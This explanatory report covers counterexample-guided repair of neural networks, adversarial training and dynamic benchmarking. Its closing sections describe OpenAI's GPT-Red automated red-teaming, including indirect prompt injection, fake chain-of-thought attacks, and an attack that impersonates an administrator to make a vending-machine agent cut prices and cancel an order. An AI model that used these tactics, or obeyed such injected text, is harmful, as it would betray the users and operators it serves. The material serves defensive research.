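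A verifier can prove that a small neural network meets a mathematical specification. If it finds a counterexample instead, the developer has to change the network's weights, and Boetius and colleagues describe several ways to do this.

A developer can try to repair a model by adding the counterexample to the training set with the correct answer and training again. This is easy to do with any model, but ordinary training minimises the average error, so it may leave the new example wrong if getting it right would make many others slightly worse.

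**Constrained training.** The developer adds a penalty for every stored counterexample $x_i$ that still violates the specification. With $J$ and $f$ as before, training minimises

$$J(\theta) + \mu \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\, -f(N_\theta(x_i))\bigr).$$

If any violation remains, the developer raises $\mu$ and trains again. The tool SpecRepair works this way. It also requires a score of at least 0.0001 instead of zero, a small overshoot that can help the loop end.

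**Minimal weight edits.** The developer looks for the smallest change to the weights that removes the counterexample, in the hope of leaving other behaviour alone. Suppose a model's score is the weighted sum $w \cdot x$, and at the counterexample $x$ it is −0.2 when it should be at least zero. The smallest sufficient change adds $0.2\,x/\lVert x \rVert^2$ to the weights. The score of any other input $z$ then changes by

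$$0.2 \times \frac{x \cdot z}{\lVert x \rVert^2}.$$

Inputs that point in a similar direction to $x$ therefore get a similar correction, inputs at right angles to it get none, and inputs pointing the opposite way get a *lower* score, so even the smallest edit can create new failures. In a deep network, the effects on other inputs are much harder to predict.

Other methods change the network's design to make repair easier. One of them guarantees that repair will end with the best solution, but it works only for networks with two-dimensional inputs.

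Boetius and colleagues compared some of these methods on straight-line models that predict a number's position in a sorted list. A database can use such predictions to find records quickly, as long as the error never exceeds a fixed limit. A straight line's worst error is always at an endpoint of an interval, so the researchers could write out the whole specification and solve it exactly. This exact method fails only when no straight line meets the specification.

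| Method | Success with an error limit of 100 | Success with an error limit of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding counterexamples to the data | 30% | 77% |
| Constrained training | 58% | 94% |
| Exact solution | 72% | 97% |

With the tighter limit, adding counterexamples to the data succeeded in fewer than half of the cases where success was possible. Each line had to fit about 19,000 numbers, so a few extra examples probably had little effect on the average error. The researchers stopped the data method after five rounds and the constrained training method after two, and more rounds might have helped both.

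### Verified repair of aircraft and digit networks

Boetius and colleagues used constrained training to repair four kinds of neural network. The main ones were networks that advise an uncrewed aircraft on how to avoid a collision and a network that recognises handwritten digits. The others were a network that predicts whether two particles will collide and one that is part of a database index. In each case, they compared a verifier that returns the worst counterexample with one that stops at the first it finds.

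| Network | Weights and biases | Repaired using the worst counterexample | Repaired using the first one found | Median accuracy with the first one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 13,305 | 28 of 34 | 34 of 34 | 99.6% |
| Digits | About 65,000 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 97.5% |
| Particle collisions | 202 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 90.2% |
| Database index | 321 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 90.9% |

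Stopping at the first counterexample worked at least as well as finding the worst one for all four kinds of network, despite the worst one's theoretical advantage, and it was usually faster for the two largest. Repair with the worst counterexample often took fewer rounds, but finding it meant searching every remaining region of inputs, which usually took more time than the fewer rounds saved. All six failures on the aircraft networks were timeouts at the three-hour limit.

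No run showed signs of going on forever. When repair failed on the smaller networks, it was generally because training couldn't remove the counterexamples already found, and a better verifier would not have fixed those failures.

The repaired networks lost little accuracy. The digit network scored 97% on test images before repair, and the median repaired version scored slightly higher. For the aircraft networks, "accuracy" means matching the original network's output on a grid of more than 24 million inputs, excluding the counterexamples. Most repaired networks matched the original on more than 99% of these inputs, but one matched it on only 96.4%.

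The researchers also tried starting with a falsifier and calling the verifier only when the falsifier found nothing more. For the digit network, a falsifier that follows the network's gradient from ten random starting points found counterexamples about ten times faster than the verifier, and using it gave the fastest repair in 70% of cases. On the aircraft networks, the same falsifier failed to find counterexamples, although all 34 networks violated the specification, so a developer who relied on it alone would have concluded that they needed no repair.

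### What a proof of repair covers

A developer can train a network on every counterexample a verifier finds until the network passes, without weakening the evidence that it satisfies the property. The verifier covers every input named in the property, so a network can't pass by memorising the counterexamples. A network that violates the property never passes, which makes the likelihood ratio in the odds formula infinite.

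But the property may be much weaker than what the developer wants. The aircraft networks score five instructions, one of which is "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can stay on course. The property requires only that this instruction is never the *least* recommended when the other aircraft is distant and slow. A network can satisfy it by moving "clear of conflict" from fifth place to fourth, and still tell the aircraft to make an unnecessary sharp turn. Such a network has overfitted to the specification rather than to the counterexamples, and the verifier cannot detect this.

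The guarantee for the digit network is even narrower. Each repair covered 25 training images and required the network to give the right answer when every pixel changed by up to 0.03. The guarantee did not cover the other 59,975 training images or any new image. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that specifications this small have no practical relevance, and say they chose them so they could run 50 repairs with each kind of verifier.

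A proof also doesn't show how many failures a repair introduces elsewhere. Agreement of 99.5% on 24 million inputs means that the recommended instruction changed on about 120,000 of them, all at points where the old network had met the property. Some of those changes could be improvements and others dangerous. The developer can't tell which by comparing the two networks, because the old one isn't a reliable guide to the right answer. Telling them apart requires other properties to verify or a separate set of tests.

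Finally, the proof applies to only one set of weights. If the developer trains the network again, even to fix an unrelated fault, the old proof no longer holds and the verifier has to run again. Rerunning it is feasible for the aircraft networks, but Boetius and colleagues describe even their digit network, which is about five times larger, as tiny compared with the best image classifiers.

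## Experiments with classifiers trained on adversarial examples

Classifiers trained on altered images or misleading text usually get better at handling the alterations they trained on. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers ran many experiments that tested whether this training also helps with other attacks and other inputs. The networks were much smaller than today's language models, but some of the problems the researchers found remain unsolved.

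### The inner attack and the outer training step

The standard description of adversarial training for images comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that is large when a network with weights $\theta$ gives image $x$ a low score for its correct label $y$. The developer wants to solve

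$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr].$$

The inner part is an attack, which looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most without altering any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, where ordinary training would use the originals. In practice, a program attacks a batch of images, takes one training step on the results, and moves on to the next batch. Unlike a CEGIS loop, it usually doesn't store old counterexamples. It attacks the same images again on every pass because the weights have changed.

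If the inner attack always found the worst change, a low loss would prove that no permitted change to the training images could fool the network. Finding the worst change is usually too slow, so developers use a falsifier. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method, which computes how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that seems to raise it:

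$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\bigr).$$

Projected gradient descent is slower and stronger. It starts from a random point within the permitted range and takes several smaller steps. At each step, it recalculates the direction and brings any pixel value outside the range back within it.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether the multi-step attack comes close to the true worst case by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The attack produced many different altered images, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists this attack will resist any attack that relies on gradients, but acknowledged that images with higher losses could exist where such attacks rarely reach.

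Their best network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of test images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. This was a record at the time, but for the other 54%, either the attacks found a counterexample or the network was wrong even without an attack. Unlike the repair loops for small verified networks, this one stopped when the training schedule ended, with many failures left.

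### Why training on a weak attack can fail

One-step attacks are attractive because they add little computation to training. But the network's weights determine the direction of the attack, so training can lower the loss by steering the attack in a less harmful direction instead of making the network more robust.

Suppose an attacker can change a one-pixel image by any $\delta$ from −1 to 1, and the loss is $1 + \delta$. The slope at $\delta = 0$ is positive, so a one-step attack from there jumps to $\delta = 1$, where the loss is 2. Training could lower the whole line, or it could leave the line almost unchanged and add a tiny dent at $\delta = 0$ that reverses the slope there. With the dent, the attack would jump to $\delta = -1$, where the loss is 0. Training would look perfect, even though an attack starting just outside the dent would still reach a loss of 2.

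Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found this effect in Inception v3, a large image classifier that Kurakin and others had earlier trained on one-step attacks. In an ordinary version of the network, the one-step and multi-step attacks had an average similarity of 0.13, where 1 means they change the image in the same direction. In the adversarially trained version, the similarity was only 0.02, so the one-step attack approximated the worst change much less closely.

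They then tried attacks calculated on one network against another. The adversarially trained network misclassified 26.6% of images when the one-step attack used its own gradients, but 36.3% when the attack used those of Inception v4, an ordinary network. Normally, an attacker who can see a network's weights should do better than one who can't. The attacks calculated on the trained network were also poor at fooling other networks, which suggests that training had weakened the attacks as well as making the network more resistant to them. Adding a small random step before the gradient calculation made the one-step attack much more effective.

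To stop a network from weakening the attacks it trains on, Tramèr and colleagues added attacks calculated on other, fixed networks to the training data. The weights of the network in training have no effect on those attacks. The resulting networks were more robust to attacks transferred from networks kept out of training, and one of them won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences. Resisting transferred attacks is less demanding than resisting an attacker who knows the weights.

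*Fast is better than free* (2020) reported that one-step training could work after all with a random starting point and suitable settings. Other settings could lead to what the paper called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against a multi-step attack suddenly fell to 0% during training, even on the training images.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run on CIFAR-10 in which the collapse came at around the thirteenth pass through the data. Accuracy against the multi-step attack dropped sharply, while accuracy against the one-step attack used in training jumped on both training and test images. A developer who tested held-out images with only the training attack would have seen a large improvement just as the defence failed. Detecting the collapse required testing with an attack that was not used in training. Regular checks with a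 multi-step attack on a few training images were enough to stop some of the failing runs in time.

Researchers have since proposed many fixes, including better starting points for the attack and a penalty that keeps gradients similar at the original and altered images. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews several and finds that they do not adequately explain why the collapse happens. *SORA* (2026) still treats the collapse as a known limitation of basic one-step training and includes that method as a baseline for newer ones.

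Multi-step training avoids the worst of this problem, but several studies found that it mainly protects against the types of attack used in training, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). For example, a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel won't necessarily resist a rotation.

### Robust overfitting

Training a network for too long on adversarial examples can make it less robust on new images, even when a strong attack generates the examples. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this robust overfitting. They measured the share of test images that a network misclassified under a multi-step attack, and compared the lowest share during training with the share at the end.

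| Image collection | Largest change to a pixel value, out of 255 | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the network's error on attacked new images was lowest just after the 100th pass through the data, when the training program first reduced its step size. From then on, the network kept improving against attacks on its training images but got worse against the same kind of attack on new ones. This is a clear case of overfitting to counterexamples, since neither the attack nor the type of image had changed. In ordinary image training, by contrast, developers can usually train for as long as they like with little harm.

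Larger networks were more robust but overfitted too. Several common remedies, such as penalising large weights or covering part of each training image, worked no better than stopping early. Stopping early also cost very little data. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them throughout training, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. It had an error of 46.9% on the test images, against 46.7% for the version they would have chosen by looking at the test images themselves. (These figures are for a smaller network than the one in the table.)

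This result also changed the interpretation of earlier progress. The TRADES method had a reported error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which looked like a substantial advance over plain multi-step training. Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on stopping training at a good moment. When they ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. When they stopped plain training early and tested it in the same way, its error was 42.3%. They concluded that plain multi-step training with early stopping could match nearly all the gains reported for newer methods.

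The only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping was combining it with 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which reduced the error to 40.2%. New images seem to have helped in a way that further attacks on the old ones did not. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) repeats the finding that conventional remedies do no better than early stopping, and proposes a training objective that accounts for the difference between a finite training set and the full range of inputs.

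### Distracting sentences

Changing one word of a text may change the right answer, so an attack on text can't just add a small amount of noise. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of a paragraph and left the question and its answer unchanged. One paragraph described John Elway winning a Super Bowl at the age of 38, and the question asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. The added sentence mentioned a quarterback called Jeff Dean, a jersey number other than 38 and a fictional "Champ Bowl". It made a leading model change its answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean".

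A program produced these distractors by altering names, numbers and other words in the question, choosing a fake answer of the right type, and combining the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar. Across 16 published models, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100. Human scores fell by only 3.4 points when the researchers added one randomly chosen distractor.

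Jia and Liang then tried to repair a model directly. They trained a model called BiDAF from scratch twice, once on the original data and once on the original data plus a distractor for every training example. They tested both versions on the same kind of distractor and on a modified kind, which came at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean".

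| Test | F1 after ordinary training | F1 after adding distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Same kind of distractor | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Modified distractor | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training recovered about 87% of the performance lost to the original distractors but only 12% of that lost to the modified ones. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a short list of fake answers. Jia and Liang changed the distractors' position and the fake answers together, so their results don't show which shortcut mattered more. A test that used new paragraphs with the old type of distractor would have missed both shortcuts.

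A follow-up, *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018), identified the same two shortcuts and used more varied distractors in training to remove them. Variety was not enough for distractors that replaced a word with its opposite. For those, the model also needed extra information about how words are related. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019), training on small gradient-based changes, as is done for images, improved ordinary reading scores but added little resistance to Jia and Liang's distractors.

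### Why repeated rounds can stall

People can invent failures that no fixed program would generate. In dynamic benchmarking, annotators write inputs to fool the latest model, the developer trains a new model on them, and the annotators then try to fool that one. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked how far this process can reduce a model's error.

This version makes the generous assumption that annotators can draw a representative sample of everything the current model gets wrong. The next training set combines the original data with all the failures collected so far. The developer then trains a new model on this set, and the model may still get a fraction $\epsilon$ of it wrong. At the end, all the models vote on each input.

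If $\epsilon$ is zero, no model repeats an earlier model's mistake, so three rounds are enough to make the majority vote correct on every input. At most one of the three models is wrong on any input, and the other two outvote it.

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1% and the starting data are typical of all inputs. The first model is wrong on up to 1% of inputs. Its failures make up half of the second training set, so the second model can repeat at most 2% of them if its error on that set is to stay within 1%. Both models are therefore wrong together on at most 0.02% of inputs. By the same reasoning, the first and third models are wrong together on at most 0.03% of inputs, and the second and third on at most 0.06%. The vote is wrong only when at least two models are wrong, so its error is at most the sum of these limits, 0.11%, which is about a ninth of the single-model limit. In general, the limit after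 three rounds is $11\epsilon^2$.

More rounds may not improve on this. Suppose there are 800 equally common inputs and $\epsilon$ is 10%. Each round's model gets the same difficult question, Q, wrong, along with 19 other inputs that no earlier model got wrong.

| | Inputs it gets wrong | Error on the starting data | Error on each earlier batch of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Q and inputs 1–19 | 2.5% | – |
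| Model 2 | Q and inputs 20–38 | 2.5% | 5% (only Q) |
| Model 3 | Q and inputs 39–57 | 2.5% | 5% (only Q) |

Every model is well within the 10% error that the developer tolerates. The pattern can continue for 20 models, after which later models can reuse earlier sets of mistakes. By then there are so many batches that later models can reuse a set with little weight in the training data. Since every model gets Q wrong, no vote can correct it, and the error permanently stays at one in 800 or higher. The annotators report Q in every round, but it never makes up more than 5% of the training set, so a model can get Q wrong and still be within the 10% limit.

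A developer could avoid this problem by requiring the new model to pass *every* stored failure, as in CEGIS, or by giving more weight to inputs that keep failing. Boosting, an older technique for combining classifiers, uses this kind of weighting and can in theory drive the error to zero. Shirali and colleagues consider it impractical here because it means reweighting the entire range of possible inputs.

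They also analyse a hierarchical design, which treats the three-round process as a single step and repeats it three times. Each new group of three models trains on the failures of the earlier groups' votes as well as its own, and the three groups then vote. This takes nine sequential rounds and limits the error to $543\epsilon^3$. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, the limit is 0.054%, which is about half the three-round limit but takes three times as many rounds. The simple design's worst-case error is at least $\epsilon^2/8$ however many rounds it uses, and the hierarchical limit falls below that only when $\epsilon$ is under about 0.02%.

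Wrong or arbitrary labels cause a different problem, because a search for failures collects a disproportionate number of them. Suppose 5% of inputs have labels that are no better than coin flips, and the model is wrong on a further 1%. The model will get about half of the coin-flip inputs wrong, or 2.5% of all inputs, so coin-flip inputs make up at least 71% of the failures that annotators find. If the developer then mixes those failures equally with the starting data, the share of coin-flip inputs rises from 5% to at least 38%.

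These are worst cases, and a real sequence of models might avoid them. To see how often real sequences do, Shirali and colleagues simulated 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on a language task. They used small networks and only examples that a similar network had already classified correctly. The average error of the vote stopped falling well before it reached zero. In the runs that ended worst, the final vote tended to repeat mistakes the early models shared, as in the example with Q.

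### Twenty rounds with human attackers

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of data collection with crowdworkers. The task was natural language inference, here deciding whether a statement follows from a paragraph. To make so many rounds affordable, they used only ten paragraphs, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and Michael Faraday.

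The researchers compared three ways of collecting statements. One group of workers wrote them without a model, a second tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout, and a third tried to fool a model that was retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, 550 per round. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers discarded statements on which too many checkers disagreed, leaving about 7,000 per group. This should have reduced the problem of arbitrary labels.

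Researchers then wrote a separate test set of about 1,000 statements on the same paragraphs, without using a model to find difficult ones. For the first four rounds, the data written without a model produced the most accurate classifier, but by round 20 the order had reversed. The classifier trained on updated-model data reached 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for humans, and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on data written without a model. The classifier trained on fixed-model data scored between the two.

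The gain was smaller for ALBERT, a model that had not been used to collect the data. Its score rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. Some of the original advantage may therefore have been specific to the model the workers were trying to fool. Most of ALBERT's improvement came from having *any* data on these paragraphs.

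Workers also found it increasingly hard to fool the updated model, while their success against the fixed one stayed roughly constant. This is better evidence of improvement than a rerun of old failures, because the workers wrote new statements each time. Updating the model also seems to have led workers to write new kinds of statement. Sentences from the updated-model group became more complex from round to round, while those from the other two groups did not. One late example requires working out from the paragraph that Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts. The group's final data had more distinct word pairs than the ordinary data, and fewer of the accidental clues that let a model guess the answer without reading the paragraph.

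All three classifiers did about as well as the model they started from on two established test sets that use other texts. The repairs generalized to new statements about the ten paragraphs but showed no sign of generalizing to other texts.

### One round in a randomised study

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, got less encouraging results from a single round. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions with no model, to fool the model BERT, or to fool the model ELECTRA. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages and received the same base pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled a model. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer to attack a model may write different questions even without a model to attack.

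For each model, the researchers made three training sets of equal size. One contained only questions that had fooled the model, and another contained random questions from the same workers, whether or not they had fooled it. The third contained questions written without a model. The table shows how often RoBERTa, a third model, gave exactly the right answer after training on each of the sets made for BERT.

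| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions from the same workers | Trained on questions written without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions others wrote to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP, also built adversarially | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

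Training on adversarial data improved performance on adversarial tests but usually hurt it on others. BERT itself did significantly better on nine of 12 outside test sets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on adversarial ones. Adding the new questions to an existing training set narrowed the differences but did not give the adversarial data a clear advantage.

The middle column is the most useful for deciding how to repair a model. A random sample of questions from workers trying to fool BERT generally made better training data than only the questions that fooled it. Keeping only the successes seems to have narrowed the data. In one set of 1,130 questions written without a model, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 in the equivalent set of successful attacks. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers rarely earned a bonus for asking about them. A model trained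 only on its predecessor's failures therefore gets few examples of the kinds of question the predecessor answered well.

### Why the studies disagree

The two experiments with crowdworkers conflict less than they seem. Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, and Wallace and colleagues also found ordinary data better for the first four rounds. A small adversarial set may contain only a few examples of each of many difficult patterns, too few for a model to learn any of them well.

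Wallace and colleagues also had much more data per passage, finishing with about 700 statements for each paragraph, whereas the BERT training sets in the randomised study had about three questions for each passage. With 700 statements, workers can cover much of what anyone might ask about a paragraph. The experiment is therefore a good imitation of a very long campaign on a narrow task, but it may be a poor guide to a broad one, where nobody could collect enough data for the same coverage.

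The choice of test mattered at least as much. The 26% reduction in errors was measured on new statements about familiar paragraphs. On unfamiliar material, neither study found a clear benefit from adversarial data. Kaushik and colleagues found that it did harm there. Wallace and colleagues found no such harm, perhaps because they started with a model already trained on three large datasets for the same task.

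The gains over 20 rounds don't contradict the theory either. Shirali and colleagues prove that progress can stall, but in their worst case it must stall only at a very low error rate. If each model is wrong about 16% of the time, roughly the final error in the 20-round experiment, their lower limit on the error is about 0.3%. Nobody could detect a limit that small on a test where people disagree with about 7% of the labels. It would matter more to a developer trying to remove the last rare failures from a model that is already very reliable.

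Time and money limited what either team could try. One round of the randomised study took seven months and about $50,000. Wallace and colleagues could finish a round in a day, but only by restricting themselves to ten paragraphs, and each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Developers can now afford many more rounds by training language models to write the attacks, as OpenAI did for Atlas.

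## Experiments with language models trained on automated attacks

In July 2026, OpenAI described what it calls the largest documented training run devoted to the safety of a language model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model of that name to attack other models, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resists far more of these attacks than earlier OpenAI models did, and some of the improvement carries over to attacks it never trained on. It is harder to tell how much carries over, because GPT-Red also wrote most of the tests.

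### How the attacker and defender train together

GPT-Red writes jailbreaks and two kinds of prompt injection. A direct injection is a message meant to override higher-ranking instructions, as when a user's message contradicts the developer's rules. An indirect injection is placed in something the model reads while working, such as the email in the Atlas case.

To get enough scenarios for indirect injections, OpenAI reused tasks it already used to train its models in ordinary abilities, such as searching the web or fixing code. In each task, it let the attacker edit one part of what the defending model would read.

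1. A program picks a task, a defending model, a place for the attack and a goal, such as leaking private data.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It can do this a limited number of times before it submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks look for attacks that break the rules. GPT-Red gets no reward for those.
4. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
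5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack *and* completes the original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rules limit GPT-Red to what a real attacker could reach. For example, it may change one search result but not the user's own configuration files. Otherwise, it could succeed by editing things no outsider can touch, and the defender would train on failures that can't happen. Jailbreak attempts must also pass two further checks. One rejects requests that already contain the harmful material and only ask the model to translate or reword it. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

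These checks apply to the attack and can miss a fault in the grader. In one direct-injection task, the instructions banned emojis and symbols, and the grading code counted a reply in Chinese as a violation. A defender trained on this example might learn not to answer in Chinese. Wallace and colleagues note that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities. These cases resemble the coin-flip labels in Shirali and colleagues' theory because a search for failures will collect a disproportionate number of them.

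In a smaller trial of the method, the attacker and defender improved in turn. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist that strategy. The attacks began as crude attempts to override earlier instructions and later became more elaborate. The later ones included fake chain-of-thought, in which hostile text imitates the model's own reasoning so that the model treats it as its own earlier reasoning.

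### Why the attacker needed several opponents

When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against only one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. If one trick breaks that defender 90% of the time, the attacker can earn almost the full reward by repeating it, and learning another would add little.

Now suppose there are nine defenders and three tricks, each of which breaks a different three of the nine 90% of the time and never works on the rest. An attacker that always uses the same trick now succeeds only 30% of the time. If it first probes each defender to find out which trick works, it can get close to 90%. Adding defenders therefore rewards the attacker for keeping several strategies and for working out which one the current defender is weak against. (Tramèr and colleagues used several networks to vary the attacks on an image classifier, though there the attacks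 came from a formula.)

In an early run with nine fixed defenders, the researchers took the attacks that had worked on one defender and tried them on the other eight, and many did not transfer. An attacker trained against a defender that did not learn became good at breaking that defender but worse at breaking others, and was more likely to repeat itself.

Variety in the attacks also matters for repair, because a defender trained against only one trick may learn only to recognise it, as the reading-comprehension model learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph. But even an attacker that produces varied attacks is limited to strategies it can discover with its tools and tasks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, conversations with several turns and attacks in images.

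### Fixed, searching and trained attackers

A developer could generate attacks more cheaply by prompting an ordinary model to write them, and could improve the attacks by letting the model test its drafts. Wallace and colleagues first compared an untrained attacker that made independent attempts with one that used the same number of queries in sequence and learned from each reply. Learning from the replies worked better, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

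They then trained three copies of a small GPT-5-series defender. The first faced an attacker that did not learn or search, the second faced one that could test its drafts, and the third faced one that also learned from the contest. All three were trained on direct injections. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most resistant on held-out tests.

This is the paper's best evidence that training the attacker improves the *defender*, since the defenders started out the same. However, the held-out tests for direct injection probably favour a defender that practised against a trained attacker. OpenAI's automated attackers generated five of the six sets of attacks, and most of those attacks came from trained attackers. The sixth, Tensor Trust, is an outside set from an online game.

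GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and was trained on a far larger scale. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares it with people on scenarios from a 2025 indirect prompt injection competition. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. GPT-5.5 without this training did about as well as the humans when it had to submit a single untested attack, and much better when it could try its drafts on the target. Some of GPT-Red's lead therefore probably comes from testing attacks before submitting them. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack GPT-Red never tries.

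GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut a price to 50 cents. It achieved its other two goals by getting the agent to order an expensive item and sell it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. On ten data-theft scenarios for a coding agent, GPT-Red and untrained GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones.

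### What GPT-5.6 trained on and what OpenAI kept back

OpenAI mixed GPT-Red's attacks into the reinforcement learning that produced GPT-5.6, along with ordinary tasks. It kept several kinds of material out.

For the test closest to the training data, the researchers tried each attack several times on a defending model and ranked the attacks by how often they worked. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area of work, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands. They then had GPT-Red write new attacks for the competition scenarios and replayed the attacks people had written for that competition.

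| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, held-out datasets and agentic coding | The attacks and, in the last two, the tasks | Resisted more than 50% on every set and 89% on the best |
| Fresh GPT-Red attacks on the competition scenarios | The attacks and scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from the competition | The attacks, scenarios and attackers | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
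| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | The individual attacks | Resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

In the first row, GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the attacks on these sets, so between 11% and 50% still appeared to work. Some of those are grading errors, since noise in the labels and rewards keeps any model from a perfect score on some tests. The attacks are also unusually strong. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of the model, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The two results are compatible, and neither measures how often a real attacker would succeed.

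The rates also measure different things, so comparing 84% with 4% exaggerates the improvement. The 84% for GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack, whereas the figure of under 4% for GPT-5.6 is the average success rate per attempt. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 46% of the time. In practice, the successes probably cluster in a few weak scenarios, so the figure for a typical scenario would be lower.

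Splitting attacks by strength is a sensible precaution, because real attackers will use whatever works best. But the two halves differ less than they appear to. Suppose every attack has a true success rate of 50% and the researchers try each one four times. The half that scored best would average 69% through luck alone, then fall back to 50% on a retest. More trials per attack would reduce this effect.

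None of these splits separates the attacks by *strategy*. The weaker and stronger halves may contain the same tricks carried out with different skill. Holding out agentic coding tests whether the model recognises a familiar trick in an unfamiliar setting, which is useful because a developer can't train on every tool an agent might use. To find out how GPT-5.6 handles an unfamiliar trick, OpenAI would have had to remove one whole class of tricks, such as fake chain-of-thought, from the training data and then test the model on it.

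### How much of the gain came from this training

The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 reflects several rounds of adversarial training and everything else that changed over five releases, not just exposure to GPT-Red. OpenAI had been adding attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors to its training data, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. A more capable model may also be better at recognizing whose instructions to follow, even without special training.

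The 5.2% is also low partly because of how the researchers chose the test. They collected the attacks from a training run that specialised in fake chain-of-thought, a class that OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red discovered. Such a run keeps attacks that worked on models of the time. A later model with no relevant training would probably have resisted some of them, just as attacks tailored to one of the nine defenders often failed on the others. But this is unlikely to account for most of a 90-point rise, especially as OpenAI knew about the class and trained against it. The result is strong evidence of *direct repair of a known class*.

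Comparing models released closer together leaves less room for other changes. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark as the company's best production model from four months earlier. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate also fell with each release from GPT-5.3 onward. Both trends are consistent with more adversarial training producing more resistance, but general capability rose over the same months and could also explain some of the improvement. Separating the two effects would require comparing GPT-5.6 with a copy trained in the same way but without the attacks. Training that copy would be very expensive, but a smaller model could be used instead, and the experiment with three small defenders comes close to this comparison.

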